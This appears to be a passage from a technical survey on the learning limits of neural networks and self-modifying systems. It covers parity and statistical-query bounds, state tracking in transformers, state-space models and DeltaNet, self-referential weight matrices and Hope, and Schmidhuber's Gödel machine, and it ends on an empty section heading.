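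### A million parity functions

A parity function picks out some of the input bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are on. With 20 input bits, each bit is either in the chosen set or not, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 parity functions. Suppose one of them produced the labels and all input patterns are equally likely.

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the right function quickly. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is in the set and 0 if it isn't. Each example then gives an equation

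s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₂₀x₂₀ = y

in which 1 + 1 counts as 0. With three bits, the examples 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 111 → 0 give s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Adding the equations from 110 and 111 leaves s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. With 20 bits, a random example rules out each wrong function with probability one half. After 30 examples, the chance that any wrong function remains is below 1 in 1,000.

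Averages provide far less information, because any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of the patterns. If a learner measures how often the label equals x₃, the result is one half unless the set contains only bit 3. A guess that gets 19 of the 20 bits right scores the same as one that gets them all wrong, so the score doesn't indicate whether a guess is close.

A cleverer query can test many functions at once, but only weakly. If all outputs are written as −1 or +1, the correlation of two functions is the average of their product. Different parity functions have zero correlation with each other, so, as in Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of a query's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. A query can have a correlation above the tolerance τ with at most 1/τ² of the functions, which is 10,000 when τ = 0.01. For all the others, the reply "no correlation" is accurate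 enough, so a query that gets it rules out at most 10,000 functions, and the learner may need at least 105 queries. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, gives a proof that every statistical query reduces to correlations like these and averages that don't involve the label, so no other kind of query avoids the limit.

A computer can easily handle 105 queries, but the number doubles with each additional bit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it as roughly 2ⁿτ² for n bits and tolerance τ. With 100 bits and the same tolerance, the learner needs more than 10²⁶ queries, while Gaussian elimination needs about 110 examples. The VC dimension of the class is only n, so the difficulty isn't caused by a shortage of data. Reyzin contrasts the VC dimension with the statistical query dimension, which is the largest number d of functions in the class whose pairwise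 correlations are all at most 1/d. For parity functions, the statistical query dimension is 2ⁿ.

However, Gaussian elimination is unreliable when labels can be wrong. If each label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, all 30 are right only about 4 per cent of the time, and a single wrong label can change the solution completely. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) gives a method for noisy parity that is faster than trying every function, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial. According to Reyzin, researchers widely believe that no efficient method exists. A learner restricted to averages cannot learn parity functions in reasonable time, but it is less vulnerable to wrong labels.

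The bound on queries holds whatever the learner computes between them. A self-modifying agent that received only such averages would therefore need just as many queries, however it changed its own program.

### Batch size and precision

Gradient training can learn more than the bound allows if its averages are precise enough to reveal individual examples. Abbe and colleagues limit each entry of the gradient to between −1 and 1 and round it to a multiple of ρ. They ask what some network with suitable starting weights could learn from batches of b examples. The table gives their results for polynomially many steps and weights, with 8 bits of precision (ρ = 1/256) as an example.

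| Batch size | With ρ = 1/256 | What training can learn |
|---|---|---|
| b < 1/(8ρ) | Up to 31 | Anything that a polynomial-time program can learn from examples |
| In between | From 32 | At least what statistical queries can learn; the upper limit is unknown |
| b well above log(n)/ρ² | Well above 65,536 | Only what statistical queries can learn |

In a batch of b examples, one example can change the average by about 1/b. If the average is rounded much more finely than this, that example's effect can still be detected. In a very large batch, the average is so close to the average over all possible examples that rounding hides the difference, and the learner gets no more information than it would from a statistical query.

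Suppose a network with a million weights trains on 100-bit parity for a million steps, with 8-bit gradients and very large batches. 10¹² statistical queries with tolerance τ = ρ/8 = 1/2,048 can imitate this training. Reyzin's survey gives a general lower bound of (dτ² − 1)/2 queries, about 10²³ here, so the training will do no better than guessing, whatever the network's design.

With small batches, Abbe and colleagues show how to extract a single example from the averages. The share of a batch that has some property is a whole number divided by b, so an error below 1/(2b) still reveals the exact count. The method then works as follows:

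1. Count the examples in a batch with each label, and choose a label at random in proportion to the counts.
2. Take a new batch, look only at examples with the chosen label, and choose the first input bit in the same way. Continue with further bits and new batches.
3. When exactly one example in a batch matches all the choices so far, read off its remaining bits, since each count is now 0 or 1. If no example matches, take another batch.

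Once training can extract examples, it can imitate any algorithm that uses them. Full-batch training can do this too, but its precision ρ must be finer than 1/(8m), where m is the size of the whole training set. For 30 examples of a parity function, 8 bits of precision are enough. The point at which full-batch training can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm is less certain. No one yet knows whether a larger network or more steps could make up for low precision.

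In an earlier paper, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that training on one example at a time can match any polynomial-time learner. They also proved that gradient descent fails on parity if it averages over all possible examples and adds a little random noise to each step. For large enough n, a network of polynomial size can't beat guessing by more than 2^(−n/10) in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, even if the variance of the noise is as small as 2^(−n/10). Noise this small in the labels would not affect Gaussian elimination. Training fails because averaging cancels almost everything that distinguishes one parity function from another, and the noise hides the rest.

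### A network that runs another learning algorithm

Abbe and Sandon prove their positive result by designing a network whose training steps carry out a chosen learning algorithm. It has two main parts:

- **A computing part** works out what to answer and what to store. Each of its units has an activation function, which turns the unit's total input into its output. The function is flat at every value the units use, so small changes to the weights have no effect on the output. The gradient for these weights is zero, and training never alters them.
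- **A memory part** stores each bit as the sign of a weight. Control units can block the path from this weight to the network's output, which makes its gradient zero and preserves the bit. When the path is open and the network gives a wrong answer, the training step reverses the sign.

A right answer produces no gradient, so the network can store an example only when its output is wrong. It therefore guesses the label at random and outputs the opposite. If the guess is right, the output is wrong, and the training step stores the example with the guessed label. Otherwise, the output is right and nothing changes. This takes about twice as many examples as the original algorithm.

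For 20-bit parity, the memory holds a small counter and 20 examples of 21 bits each, which take 420 bits in all. When a new input arrives, the computing part checks whether it is a sum of stored inputs, again counting 1 + 1 as 0. If it is, the network adds the labels of those stored inputs in the same way and outputs the result. Otherwise it tries to store the new example. After about 40 examples, it has usually stored enough to answer every later input correctly.

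The version for larger batches requires much more training. To imitate an algorithm that uses m examples with n-bit inputs, with an added loss of at most δ, Abbe and colleagues use up to 20m(n + 1)/δ steps. For 30 examples of 20-bit parity and δ = 0.01, this is 1.26 million steps, or about 39 million examples in batches of 31.

The starting weights don't depend on which parity function the network has to learn, and they needn't be specific to parity. Abbe and Sandon note that the network could instead run a general algorithm that learns anything learnable within a chosen polynomial limit on examples and time.

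### Whether the construction matters

One objection is that nobody trains networks this way. Abbe and Sandon call their choices "in many ways unreasonable", because they use an unusual activation function and deliberately make the step size far too large. Abbe and colleagues likewise say their networks look nothing like those in current practice.

An experiment by Abbe and Sandon supports the objection. They trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers and random starting weights on 1,000 images of a 13 × 13 grid. Each label showed whether the image had an odd or even number of black squares. The network learned the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination could find the rule from about 180 examples if given the squares as bits.

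The constructions therefore don't explain why ordinary networks succeed, but they do refute the general claim that a fixed training rule must be weaker than a system that can adopt any efficient learning algorithm. The starting weights can contain the algorithm, much as a universal machine's tape contains a program. A designer has to supply those weights, but a self-modifying system also needs a starting program. Conversely, an ordinary program can carry out gradient training step by step. When precision is fine enough, gradient training and ordinary programs can therefore learn the same things, with at most polynomial differences in the computing resources they use.

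It is also unclear how much the negative result matters in practice. Parity is an extreme case, and Abbe and Sandon expect functions that classify images or sounds to be easier because they correlate with simpler features. For example, whether a photograph was taken outdoors correlates with whether its top left pixel is sky blue. Parity functions of only a few bits are manageable too. If exactly three of the 20 bits count, there are only 1,140 candidates, and a network can compute them all in its first layer. But Reyzin shows that decision trees and finite automata can encode parity functions, so these more familiar classes are also hard to learn from statistical queries.

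### Training on intermediate steps

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the examples also include intermediate results. Suppose the hidden set contains bits 3, 7 and 12, and each example gives the running parity: x₃, then the parity of x₃ and x₇, then the parity of all three. A learner can ask how often the first value equals each of the 20 bits. It always equals bit 3 and equals each of the others half the time, so a tolerance of 0.2 is enough to tell them apart. The learner then takes the parity of that value and each remaining bit to find which bit produces the next value, and repeats this for each later value. This takes at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 queries, or 5,050 with 100 bits. But whoever provides the running values must already know the set or have some other way to compute them.

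Recent work proves similar results for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. According to *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a 2024 paper by Kim and Suzuki proved that transformers can learn parity efficiently from chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to tell whether a string has an odd or even number of b's. During training, this transformer receives the correct earlier steps instead of its own.

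Further training can remove the written steps. In *Learning through Internalization*, a simplified one-layer transformer first learns a hidden parity from full chains. Training then shortens the chains until the model answers in one step. The model has a big advantage because its activation function is 0 at even whole numbers and 1 at odd ones. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) obtains a similar result with log₂ k layers for a parity of k bits, so 16 bits need four layers. The proof requires batches that grow faster than n² and gradient errors that shrink faster than 1/n².

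The same paper says that without intermediate supervision, no iterative algorithm with polynomially many samples and queries can do noticeably better than guessing. This claim can hold only for methods that rely on gradients of limited accuracy, because Gaussian elimination solves the problem from slightly more than n examples.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) separates the effect of training on intermediate results from that of writing them out. It reports the following results for small transformers on parity:

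| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| With a written chain | Accuracy of 1.000 at every length from 8 to 256 |
| With a written chain, then erasing it at test time | Accuracy between 0.493 and 0.509 |
| On the final answer only | Accuracy of 0.66 at length 8 and 0.50 beyond |
| With meaningless filler in place of the chain | Accuracy of 0.66 at length 8 and 0.50 beyond |
| On running results, without a written chain | Success in 15 of 18 runs |

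Filler, which gives a model extra positions to compute in but no extra information, didn't help. Training on running results usually worked even when the model wrote nothing down. So in these experiments, the information in the intermediate targets made parity learnable, although models trained with a written chain still needed to write it out to answer.

The theory doesn't yet explain all of this. The parity of all the bits is a single target function, so the argument about a million candidates doesn't apply. The difficulty must come from the network, its starting weights and the way it trains. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee for this task with a chain of thought than without one, but a weak guarantee doesn't prove that learning will fail. The paper also notes that the general version of another explanation is still a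 conjecture.

### What to state before calling a training rule weak

A claim that a training rule can't learn something should specify four conditions:

- **Precision:** how finely the training rounds its gradients, and how much noise it adds. "Gradient descent" with exact arithmetic is a different method from gradient descent with 8-bit gradients.
- **Batch size:** how many examples each gradient averages over, and whether they are new at each step. This number means little without the precision.
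- **Initialisation:** whether the starting weights are random or designed, and what restrictions they satisfy. Abbe and colleagues cite a result that merely requiring the network's output to start near zero can significantly change what training can learn.
- **Step budget:** how many steps the training may take, and how many weights it may change in each. Abbe and Sandon prove that even training on single examples fails on parity for up to 2^(n/24) steps if each step changes far fewer than n/log n weights and each weight has only about log n bits.

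Anyone comparing the rule with a self-modifying system should also check that both receive the same information. If the training rule gets only rounded averages while the self-modifying system can read individual examples or intermediate results, its advantage may come entirely from that extra information.

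## Bounding what a neural network's memory update can do

A language model or other sequence model still changes state after training. As it reads a text, it stores information about what it has read, and its later answers depend on that memory. Its weights usually no longer change, so it updates its memory by a fixed formula. The form of this formula limits which sequences the model can follow, much as machine A's weighted sum limits which functions A can compute.

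### Following five objects

State tracking means working out the current state of something from a list of changes to it. Suppose red, blue, green, white and black balls lie in positions 1 to 5, and the list is "swap 1 and 3, swap 3 and 5, swap 4 and 2". The red ball moves to position 3 and then to position 5. If the swap of 3 and 5 came first, the red ball would end in position 3, so a model must track the order of the swaps as well as which ones occur.

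Five balls have 120 possible arrangements, so a finite automaton with 120 states can track them through any number of rearrangements. The task is difficult for many neural networks because their designers chose update rules that a computer can apply to a whole text in parallel, which makes training fast.

Circuit theory studies how far parallel work can speed up a task. A circuit passes bits through layers of simple gates. If all the gates in a layer work at once, the number of layers determines how long the circuit takes. The class TC0 contains the tasks that circuits can do with the same number of layers for inputs of any length. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and it outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1, like a simple version of machine A. In the class NC1, gates take at most two inputs, but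 the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

Following five balls is in NC1. A circuit can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and continue until one rearrangement is left. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and eleven for 2,048. Every task in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe that NC1 contains other tasks too, but nobody has proved it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that five objects make a good test because any other state-tracking task in NC1 can be converted into one about rearranging five objects. If a circuit with a constant number of layers could follow the balls, TC0 and NC1 would therefore be the same.

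### Why transformers and early state-space models fall short

A state-space model keeps a list of numbers h as its memory and updates it after each symbol x by

h' = Ah + Bx

where A and B are matrices. In S4, an early model of this kind, A is the same for every symbol. In Mamba, A depends on the symbol but is diagonal, which means that it multiplies each number in the memory separately. Because these models update their memory step by step, people expected them to track state better than transformers, which an earlier proof had confined to TC0. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that S4 and Mamba have the same limit.

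The proof starts from how an early input affects the final memory. Each later symbol multiplies that input's contribution by another matrix, so the final memory depends on long products of matrices. In S4 such a product is a power of a single matrix, and in Mamba it is a set of ordinary products of numbers. Circuits with a constant number of layers can compute both, so they can find the final memory without processing the symbols in order. Unless TC0 and NC1 are the same, no S4 or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can therefore track five objects over inputs of every length. The proof allows the precision of the model's numbers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

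The limit also applies to tracking a chess game from a list of start and destination squares, because Merrill and colleagues found a sequence of twelve moves that swaps two pieces. It doesn't apply when each symbol can select a full matrix instead of a diagonal one, because a single layer can then imitate any finite automaton.

Merrill and colleagues also trained models on three sets of 60 operations: the rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, addition modulo 60, and a mixed set in which order matters. They recorded how many layers each model needed for more than 90 per cent accuracy. A simple recurrent network and a model with full matrices needed one layer at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences of both the rearrangements and the mixed set. TC0 circuits can handle the mixed set, so the experiment alone can't distinguish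 a task that a model cannot represent from one that it can represent but fails to learn.

The theorem concerns a single pass through the input. A language model that writes down the arrangement after every swap can read it back before the next swap, so it can carry out as many sequential steps as it has room to write down.

### Parity with a one-number memory

Working out the parity of a whole input amounts to following two objects that swap places at every 1. It lies within TC0, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Let the memory be a single number h that starts at 1, and let the update be

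h' = a·h

where a depends on the symbol. If a is 1 for the symbol 0 and −1 for the symbol 1, the input 1011 takes h from 1 to −1, −1, 1 and finally −1. The negative sign shows that the number of ones is odd. This memory needs only one bit and works at every length.

Now suppose a must lie between 0 and 1, as in the original Mamba. After k ones, h is aᵏ. If a is 1, h never changes, and if a is 0, h falls to 0 at the first one and stays there. For any value of a in between, h shrinks with each one. Suppose a is ½ and the memory can hold only multiples of 1/1,024, rounding towards zero. Then h is 1/1,024 after ten ones and 0 after eleven or more. A readout that lists the right answer for each value of h could be correct for up to eleven ones, but not for both eleven and twelve. With finer rounding, the readout would still fail, but after more ones.

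Adding 1 to the memory for each 1 in the input doesn't solve the problem either. The memory then holds a count, but an 8-bit number can't exceed 255, and the readout still has to distinguish odd counts from even ones. Precision that grows with the input's length would leave room for the count, which is why a model of fixed precision can fail to compute parity even though parity is in TC0.

*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extended this argument to whole matrices. An eigenvalue is a number by which a matrix multiplies some vector without otherwise changing it. The paper proved that a model with linear updates, fixed precision and a fixed number of layers can solve parity at every length only if one of its matrices has a negative or complex eigenvalue. Counting modulo 3 requires a complex eigenvalue, for instance from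 a rotation by 120 degrees, because at fixed precision, repeated multiplication by a real number eventually settles on one value or alternates between two.

Computing parity requires both a negative eigenvalue and an update that depends on the input. If a were −1 for both symbols, h would change sign at every zero too and record only whether the input's length was odd. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) discusses this failure in S4D, a version of S4 whose matrix doesn't depend on the input.

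### Swaps as reflections

DeltaNet, another model with linear updates, can mix the numbers in its memory. For each symbol it computes a key k, which is a vector of length 1, and a step size β, and it multiplies the memory by

I − βkkᵀ

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Suppose the memory holds two numbers, p and q, and k is (1/√2, −1/√2). The update subtracts β(p − q)/2 from p and adds the same amount to q. With β = 1, both numbers become their average, and the memory no longer shows which was larger. With β = 2, p and q change places. Geometrically, this is a reflection.

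The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so it can average two numbers but never swap them. Grazzi and colleagues doubled the range of β, which lets the eigenvalue 1 − β run from −1 to 1, and made a similar change to Mamba. Neither change requires more computation. They trained the models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 40 to 256. The scores below are the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

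| Model | Eigenvalues | Parity | Arithmetic modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

The arithmetic problems had no brackets. A finite automaton cannot solve the version with brackets, and no model in the experiment scored above 0.26 on it.

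Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of 32 symbols that rearranged five objects. When every symbol either swapped two objects or left them all alone, the modified DeltaNet learned the task with one layer, while the original with five layers barely got beyond the training length. When a symbol could be any rearrangement, every model's accuracy fell to zero before length 30. Some rearrangements of five objects take four swaps, and DeltaNet can make only one reflection per symbol. When each rearrangement was spread over four symbols, a five-layer DeltaNet stayed accurate up to about 200 symbols, or 50 rearrangements.

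In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) instead let the model make several reflections per symbol. They trained one-layer models on two million sequences of 128 rearrangements and tested them on sequences of up to 512. With three objects, the models needed two reflections per symbol to be reliable beyond the training length, and with five objects they needed four, as the theory predicts. When eigenvalues were limited to between 0 and 1, no number of reflections was enough, even at the training length.

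Two reflections were enough for four objects, although the theory suggests three. The 24 rearrangements of four objects correspond to the rotations of a cube, which permute its four long diagonals, and any three-dimensional rotation can be made from two reflections. When Siems and colleagues checked whether a trained model used this shortcut, they found that one of its 12 heads, which are parallel memories, had both step sizes close to 2 for all 24 rearrangements and keys that lay almost entirely in three dimensions. Two reflections were also enough for the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, which correspond to the rotations of a dodecahedron.

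Extra reflections slow the layer down. A layer with one reflection per symbol took about 0.006 seconds to process 8,192 symbols, and a layer with four took 0.020. Extra reflections also help little or not at all on some tasks. On parity, DeltaNet and the version with four reflections both scored 0.982, and on arithmetic with brackets the score rose only from 0.281 to 0.342.

Allowing negative eigenvalues has little effect on performance in ordinary language tasks. When Grazzi and colleagues made this change, the average benchmark score fell from 46.1 to 45.8 for a DeltaNet with 340 million weights and rose from 47.3 to 48.2 for a Mamba model with 370 million. But the DeltaNet predicted code and mathematics better after the change.

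*Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds reflections to Mamba-3 so that a single block can follow changes whose order matters. It reports that the modified model's performance relative to models like DeltaNet depends on the task. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) considers swaps that may or may not have happened. A model can follow n objects through known swaps with n − 1 numbers (4 for five objects), but storing the probability of every arrangement takes n! numbers (120 for five objects).

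### Memory made of weights

DeltaNet's memory is usually a matrix, which one can also regard as the weights of a second network. Kazuki Irie, Róbert Csordás and Jürgen Schmidhuber take this view in *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions*. In a fast weight programmer, a "slow" network with fixed weights reads each symbol and computes a key k, a value v and a query q. The "fast" network is a matrix W that starts at zero. Leaving out some details, it changes at every symbol and gives an output as follows:

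W' = W + vkᵀ

output = W'q

This rule can only add to what is already there. DeltaNet uses the delta rule instead, which first subtracts the value that W currently gives for the key:

W' = W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

Machine B is the special case in which W is a row of 16 numbers, k is 1 at the position of the current input pattern and 0 elsewhere, v is the label, and β is 1. Wk is then the entry stored for that pattern, and the update replaces it with the label.

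A self-referential weight matrix has no separate slow network. The matrix W itself turns each input x into an output y, a key k, a query q and a step size β. It also produces the value v by acting on the query:

(y, k, q, β) = Wx

v = Wq

W' = W + σ(β)(v − Wk)kᵀ

Here σ maps β to a value between 0 and 1. The update can change every row of W, including those that produce the next key, query and step size, so an early symbol can change how the layer updates itself after later ones. Training sets only the starting value of W. DeltaNet is a learning algorithm in the sense used for machines A and B. The self-referential matrix is a self-modifying system because some of the numbers that govern its updates are in the part that can change.

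Irie and colleagues tested these models on formal languages. They trained on strings with lengths below 50 and tested on lengths from 51 to 100, where "length" means n for strings of n a's, n b's and n c's. An answer counted as correct only if the model was right at every position. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Parity, trained lengths | Parity, longer | Even number of a's, longer | n a's, n b's and n c's, longer |
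|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 100 |
| Fast weights, adding only | 77.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 100 |
| DeltaNet | 97.3 | 11.8 | 0 | 100 |
| DeltaNet with its output fed back | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Self-referential matrix | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The delta rule improved scores on a bracket-matching task in which one symbol cancels everything before it. On the longer inputs, a single layer that could only add to its memory scored 41.1 per cent, while DeltaNet scored 100 per cent.

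The self-referential matrix beat plain DeltaNet on parity, but so did a version of DeltaNet that keeps its slow weights fixed and takes its last output as an input. In both, the update depends non-linearly on the current memory, so the eigenvalue theorem doesn't apply. Grazzi and colleagues later reached a perfect parity score with a fixed linear rule by doubling the range of β, and training remained easy to run in parallel. Parity therefore doesn't require self-modification, and Irie and colleagues call for more work on what self-reference adds. Their scores are also the best from a search over 1,458 combinations of settings, so they show what each model can learn under some settings, not what it will typically learn.

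### Nested Learning and Hope

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of memory as learning to a whole model. It describes a model and its training as a set of learning problems, each with its own data and update rate. In a transformer, the attention memory changes with every symbol, while the feedforward blocks, which hold much of what the model learned in training, never change during use. The paper's continuum memory system adds rates between these extremes with a chain of blocks, each of which updates after a set number of symbols.

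Suppose three blocks update every 16, 256 and 4,096 symbols, respectively. Over a text of 4,096 symbols, they change 256 times, 16 times and once. The slowest block can keep information that the faster ones have overwritten, and Behrouz and colleagues argue that this makes the model less likely to forget. But on a text of 1,000 symbols, the slowest block never changes, so it can't help the model track anything within that text.

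Hope combines this chain with a self-modifying memory. *VisionHOPE* (2026) describes this memory as five linked memories that store content, produce keys and values, and control the learning rate and how much old content to keep. The stored content and the learning rule can therefore change together. Behrouz and colleagues, who designed Hope, call its results promising in language modelling, continual learning and work with long texts, but they ran these tests themselves.

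*VisionHOPE* adapts Hope's self-modifying part to images and reports that the unrestricted update is unstable, a problem the new design addresses by controlling the step size. Large steps can make errors grow. The delta rule with step size β multiplies the error for a key of length 1 by 1 − β at each step. With β = 3, an error of 1 becomes −2, then 4, then −8, and reaches 1,024 after ten steps. A system that sets its own step size therefore needs a limit on it, either fixed or learned. *VisionHOPE* leaves out the continuum memory, which would need an additional learning objective for images, so it doesn't test Hope as a whole.

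### What stays fixed while the models run

The models differ in how much of themselves they can change as they read:

| Model | Fixed part | Changeable part |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | All weights | A record of the symbols so far, which grows |
| S4 | All weights, including A | A list of numbers |
| Mamba | The weights that compute A from each symbol | A list of numbers |
| DeltaNet and DeltaProduct | The slow weights and the number of reflections per symbol | The fast weights |
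| Self-referential matrix | The update equations and the size of W | All of W |
| Hope | The update equations, the sizes of the memories and the update schedule | The linked memories and the blocks in the chain |

The transformer is the only model in the table whose memory grows with its input, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, it can't track five objects through inputs of every length in one pass. Its fixed number of layers limits what it can do with that memory. Behrouz and colleagues treat initial training as a slower level of learning, so all the trained weights would count as part of what the system can change.

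### Success at the lengths tested

The usual error with these models is to assume that a model that succeeds at the tested lengths can handle every length. Suppose training on parity gives a one-number memory with a = −0.99 for each 1 instead of −1, and the memory again holds multiples of 1/1,024 and rounds towards zero. The sign of h is right for any input with up to 293 ones, so the model gets a perfect score on every test up to length 256. After 294 ones, h reaches 0 and stays there.

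Real models show the same pattern. Irie and colleagues report that many versions of DeltaNet and the self-referential matrix were perfect at the trained lengths but not at longer ones. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) trained models to combine rearrangements of five objects and found signs that transformers, and to a lesser extent Mamba, learn largely separate solutions for each length. Such a model can do well at every length in its training data without learning a rule that carries over to the next length.

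In some cases, a model that scores perfectly on the lengths tested can't be correct at every length. A self-referential matrix with eight inputs and eight outputs has 25 rows and 8 columns, so it holds 200 numbers, or 6,400 bits at 32 bits each. It is therefore a finite automaton and can't recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's for every n. The self-referential models still scored 100 per cent on that language for n up to 100. The same argument applies to Hope if its memories have a fixed size and precision, however it rewrites them.

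A model can also fail a test that its architecture is able to pass. Siems and colleagues prove that a two-layer DeltaNet can follow three objects in sequences of any length, but the two-layer models they trained performed poorly on this task. A claim about every length needs both a proof about the update rule and evidence that training found the solution in the proof, such as the step sizes close to 2 in the model that followed four objects.

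## Applying the bounds to proposed self-modifying architectures

The self-referential matrix and Hope can change many of the numbers that control their updates, but they can't replace the equations that contain them. Other proposals let a system rewrite its whole program. These proposals differ most in their rule for accepting a rewrite. The Gödel machine requires a proof that the change is useful, while recent coding agents run the changed program and check its test scores.

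### How the Gödel machine works

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program is named after Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 work on the limits of proof used formulas that refer to themselves.

The hardware is an ordinary computer with a transition function that never changes. At the start, its software p has two parts. One interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. The machine's goal is to maximise a utility u, usually the expected total reward over the rest of its life.

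Every proof starts from axioms, which cover:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's state;
- the rewards, and the costs of computing and acting;
- the environment, for example a set of probability distributions that includes the true one;
- arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of strings;
- the starting state, including the full text of p;
- the utility function.

A description of p can be part of p without circularity, just as a program can print its own text. The machine then works as follows:

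1. The searcher runs programs called proof techniques. Each can add an axiom to a proof or apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems, but it has no instruction that could write down an invalid step.
2. A proof technique can also write a candidate program, *switchprog*, that would carry out a rewrite.
3. The instruction *check* examines the last theorem in the proof. The theorem must state that, at some time t₁, u is higher if the machine switches to *switchprog* than if it continues with p.
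4. If enough time remains before t₁, *check* sets a switch bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to *switchprog*. No other instruction can do this.
5. *Switchprog* may then rewrite all the software, including the proof searcher, the axioms and the utility function.

Another instruction reads part of the memory and records its contents as a theorem, so proofs can also use what the machine has observed.

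Schmidhuber proves that any such switch is "globally optimal", meaning that switching is worth more than letting the old software continue, including any later rewrites it would make. Suppose a rewrite found today would bring the machine 110 units of reward over the rest of its life, but if it kept searching, it would find another rewrite tomorrow and earn 120, even after accounting for the time spent searching. The theorem that *check* requires is then false, so true axioms can't prove it and the machine keeps searching. A far better program than the one it eventually switches to may still exist, if the old searcher would never have found it.

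The same test protects the goal. The machine can adopt a new utility function only if it proves that the change is better according to the old one.

### Objections to the Gödel machine

Some useful changes have no proof. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine doesn't make any change that it can't prove is an improvement. Engineers constantly adopt changes without proof because tests suggest that they work, which counts against Schmidhuber's reply that humans can't do much in such cases either. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) points out that a testing tool designed for one setup can confuse a coding agent in another, even though giving the agent more tools may seem helpful. Schmidhuber's machine can use test results too, since its axioms include probability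 theory, but someone must first supply axioms that connect those results with future rewards.

The search may also take far too long. In phase i, it runs every proof technique w with an assigned probability P(w) of at least 2⁻ⁱ, for 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. If there are two equally likely instructions, a technique of ten instructions has a probability of 1/1,024. If it needs 500 steps, it succeeds in phase 19, where it gets 512, but by then the search may have taken about a million steps, 2,000 times as many as it needed. For a technique of 100 instructions, the multiple could exceed 10³⁰. Because the multiple doesn't depend on the difficulty of the task, Schmidhuber can still prove that the search time grows at the best possible rate.

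Schmidhuber replies that the machine can improve its own searcher, and that some proofs should be short. For example, to justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, the machine only has to show that the rewriting takes a negligible part of its lifetime. It doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. But the original searcher still has to find the first such proof. Schmidhuber leaves open which theorems a designer should add as axioms to give the machine a quick start.

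A further objection is that the optimality theorem assumes the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. Schmidhuber notes that when repeating one simple action brings the most reward, the machine may delete its proof searcher to act faster. If the axiom about that reward is wrong, the machine has deleted the part it would need to correct the mistake. Axioms that allow for several possible environments reduce this risk, but they can also be wrong.

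*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) raises another logical problem. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. The machine therefore can't justify a new proof searcher by arguing in general that whatever it proves will be true. Schmidhuber answers that a valid proof of usefulness already takes all later changes into account. This is correct, but it doesn't make such a proof easier to find. The problem should matter less for changes that only produce the same results sooner.

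The other problem is the procrastination paradox. If delay does no harm, switching now is no better than switching one step later, so a test that requires strict improvement may fail at every step. Schmidhuber offers an alternative test that accepts any switch at least as good as continuing, so a tie no longer prevents the switch.

### What the Gödel machine could gain over a fixed program

When a Gödel machine runs on a computer, its fixed part is the hardware's transition function, so all the bounds for a universal machine with a fixed table apply. It computes only computable functions, fails to identify some of them from examples, and is subject to the log t bound on information when it has no input.

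Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could save time by rewriting itself, but on some problems a fixed program is already close to optimal. Schmidhuber compares the machine with Marcus Hutter's HSEARCH, an algorithm whose proof searcher never changes. For any well-defined problem, HSEARCH is nearly as fast as the fastest program that provably solves it within a proven time, apart from a start-up time that doesn't depend on the input. That start-up time may be enormous. The Gödel machine might prove that it can avoid most of it, which would matter a great deal in practice even though the running time would grow at the same rate. Whether such proofs exist and how long they take to find depend on the task and the axioms. Schmidhuber's paper proves theorems and reports no experiments.

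### Hall's question about a threshold

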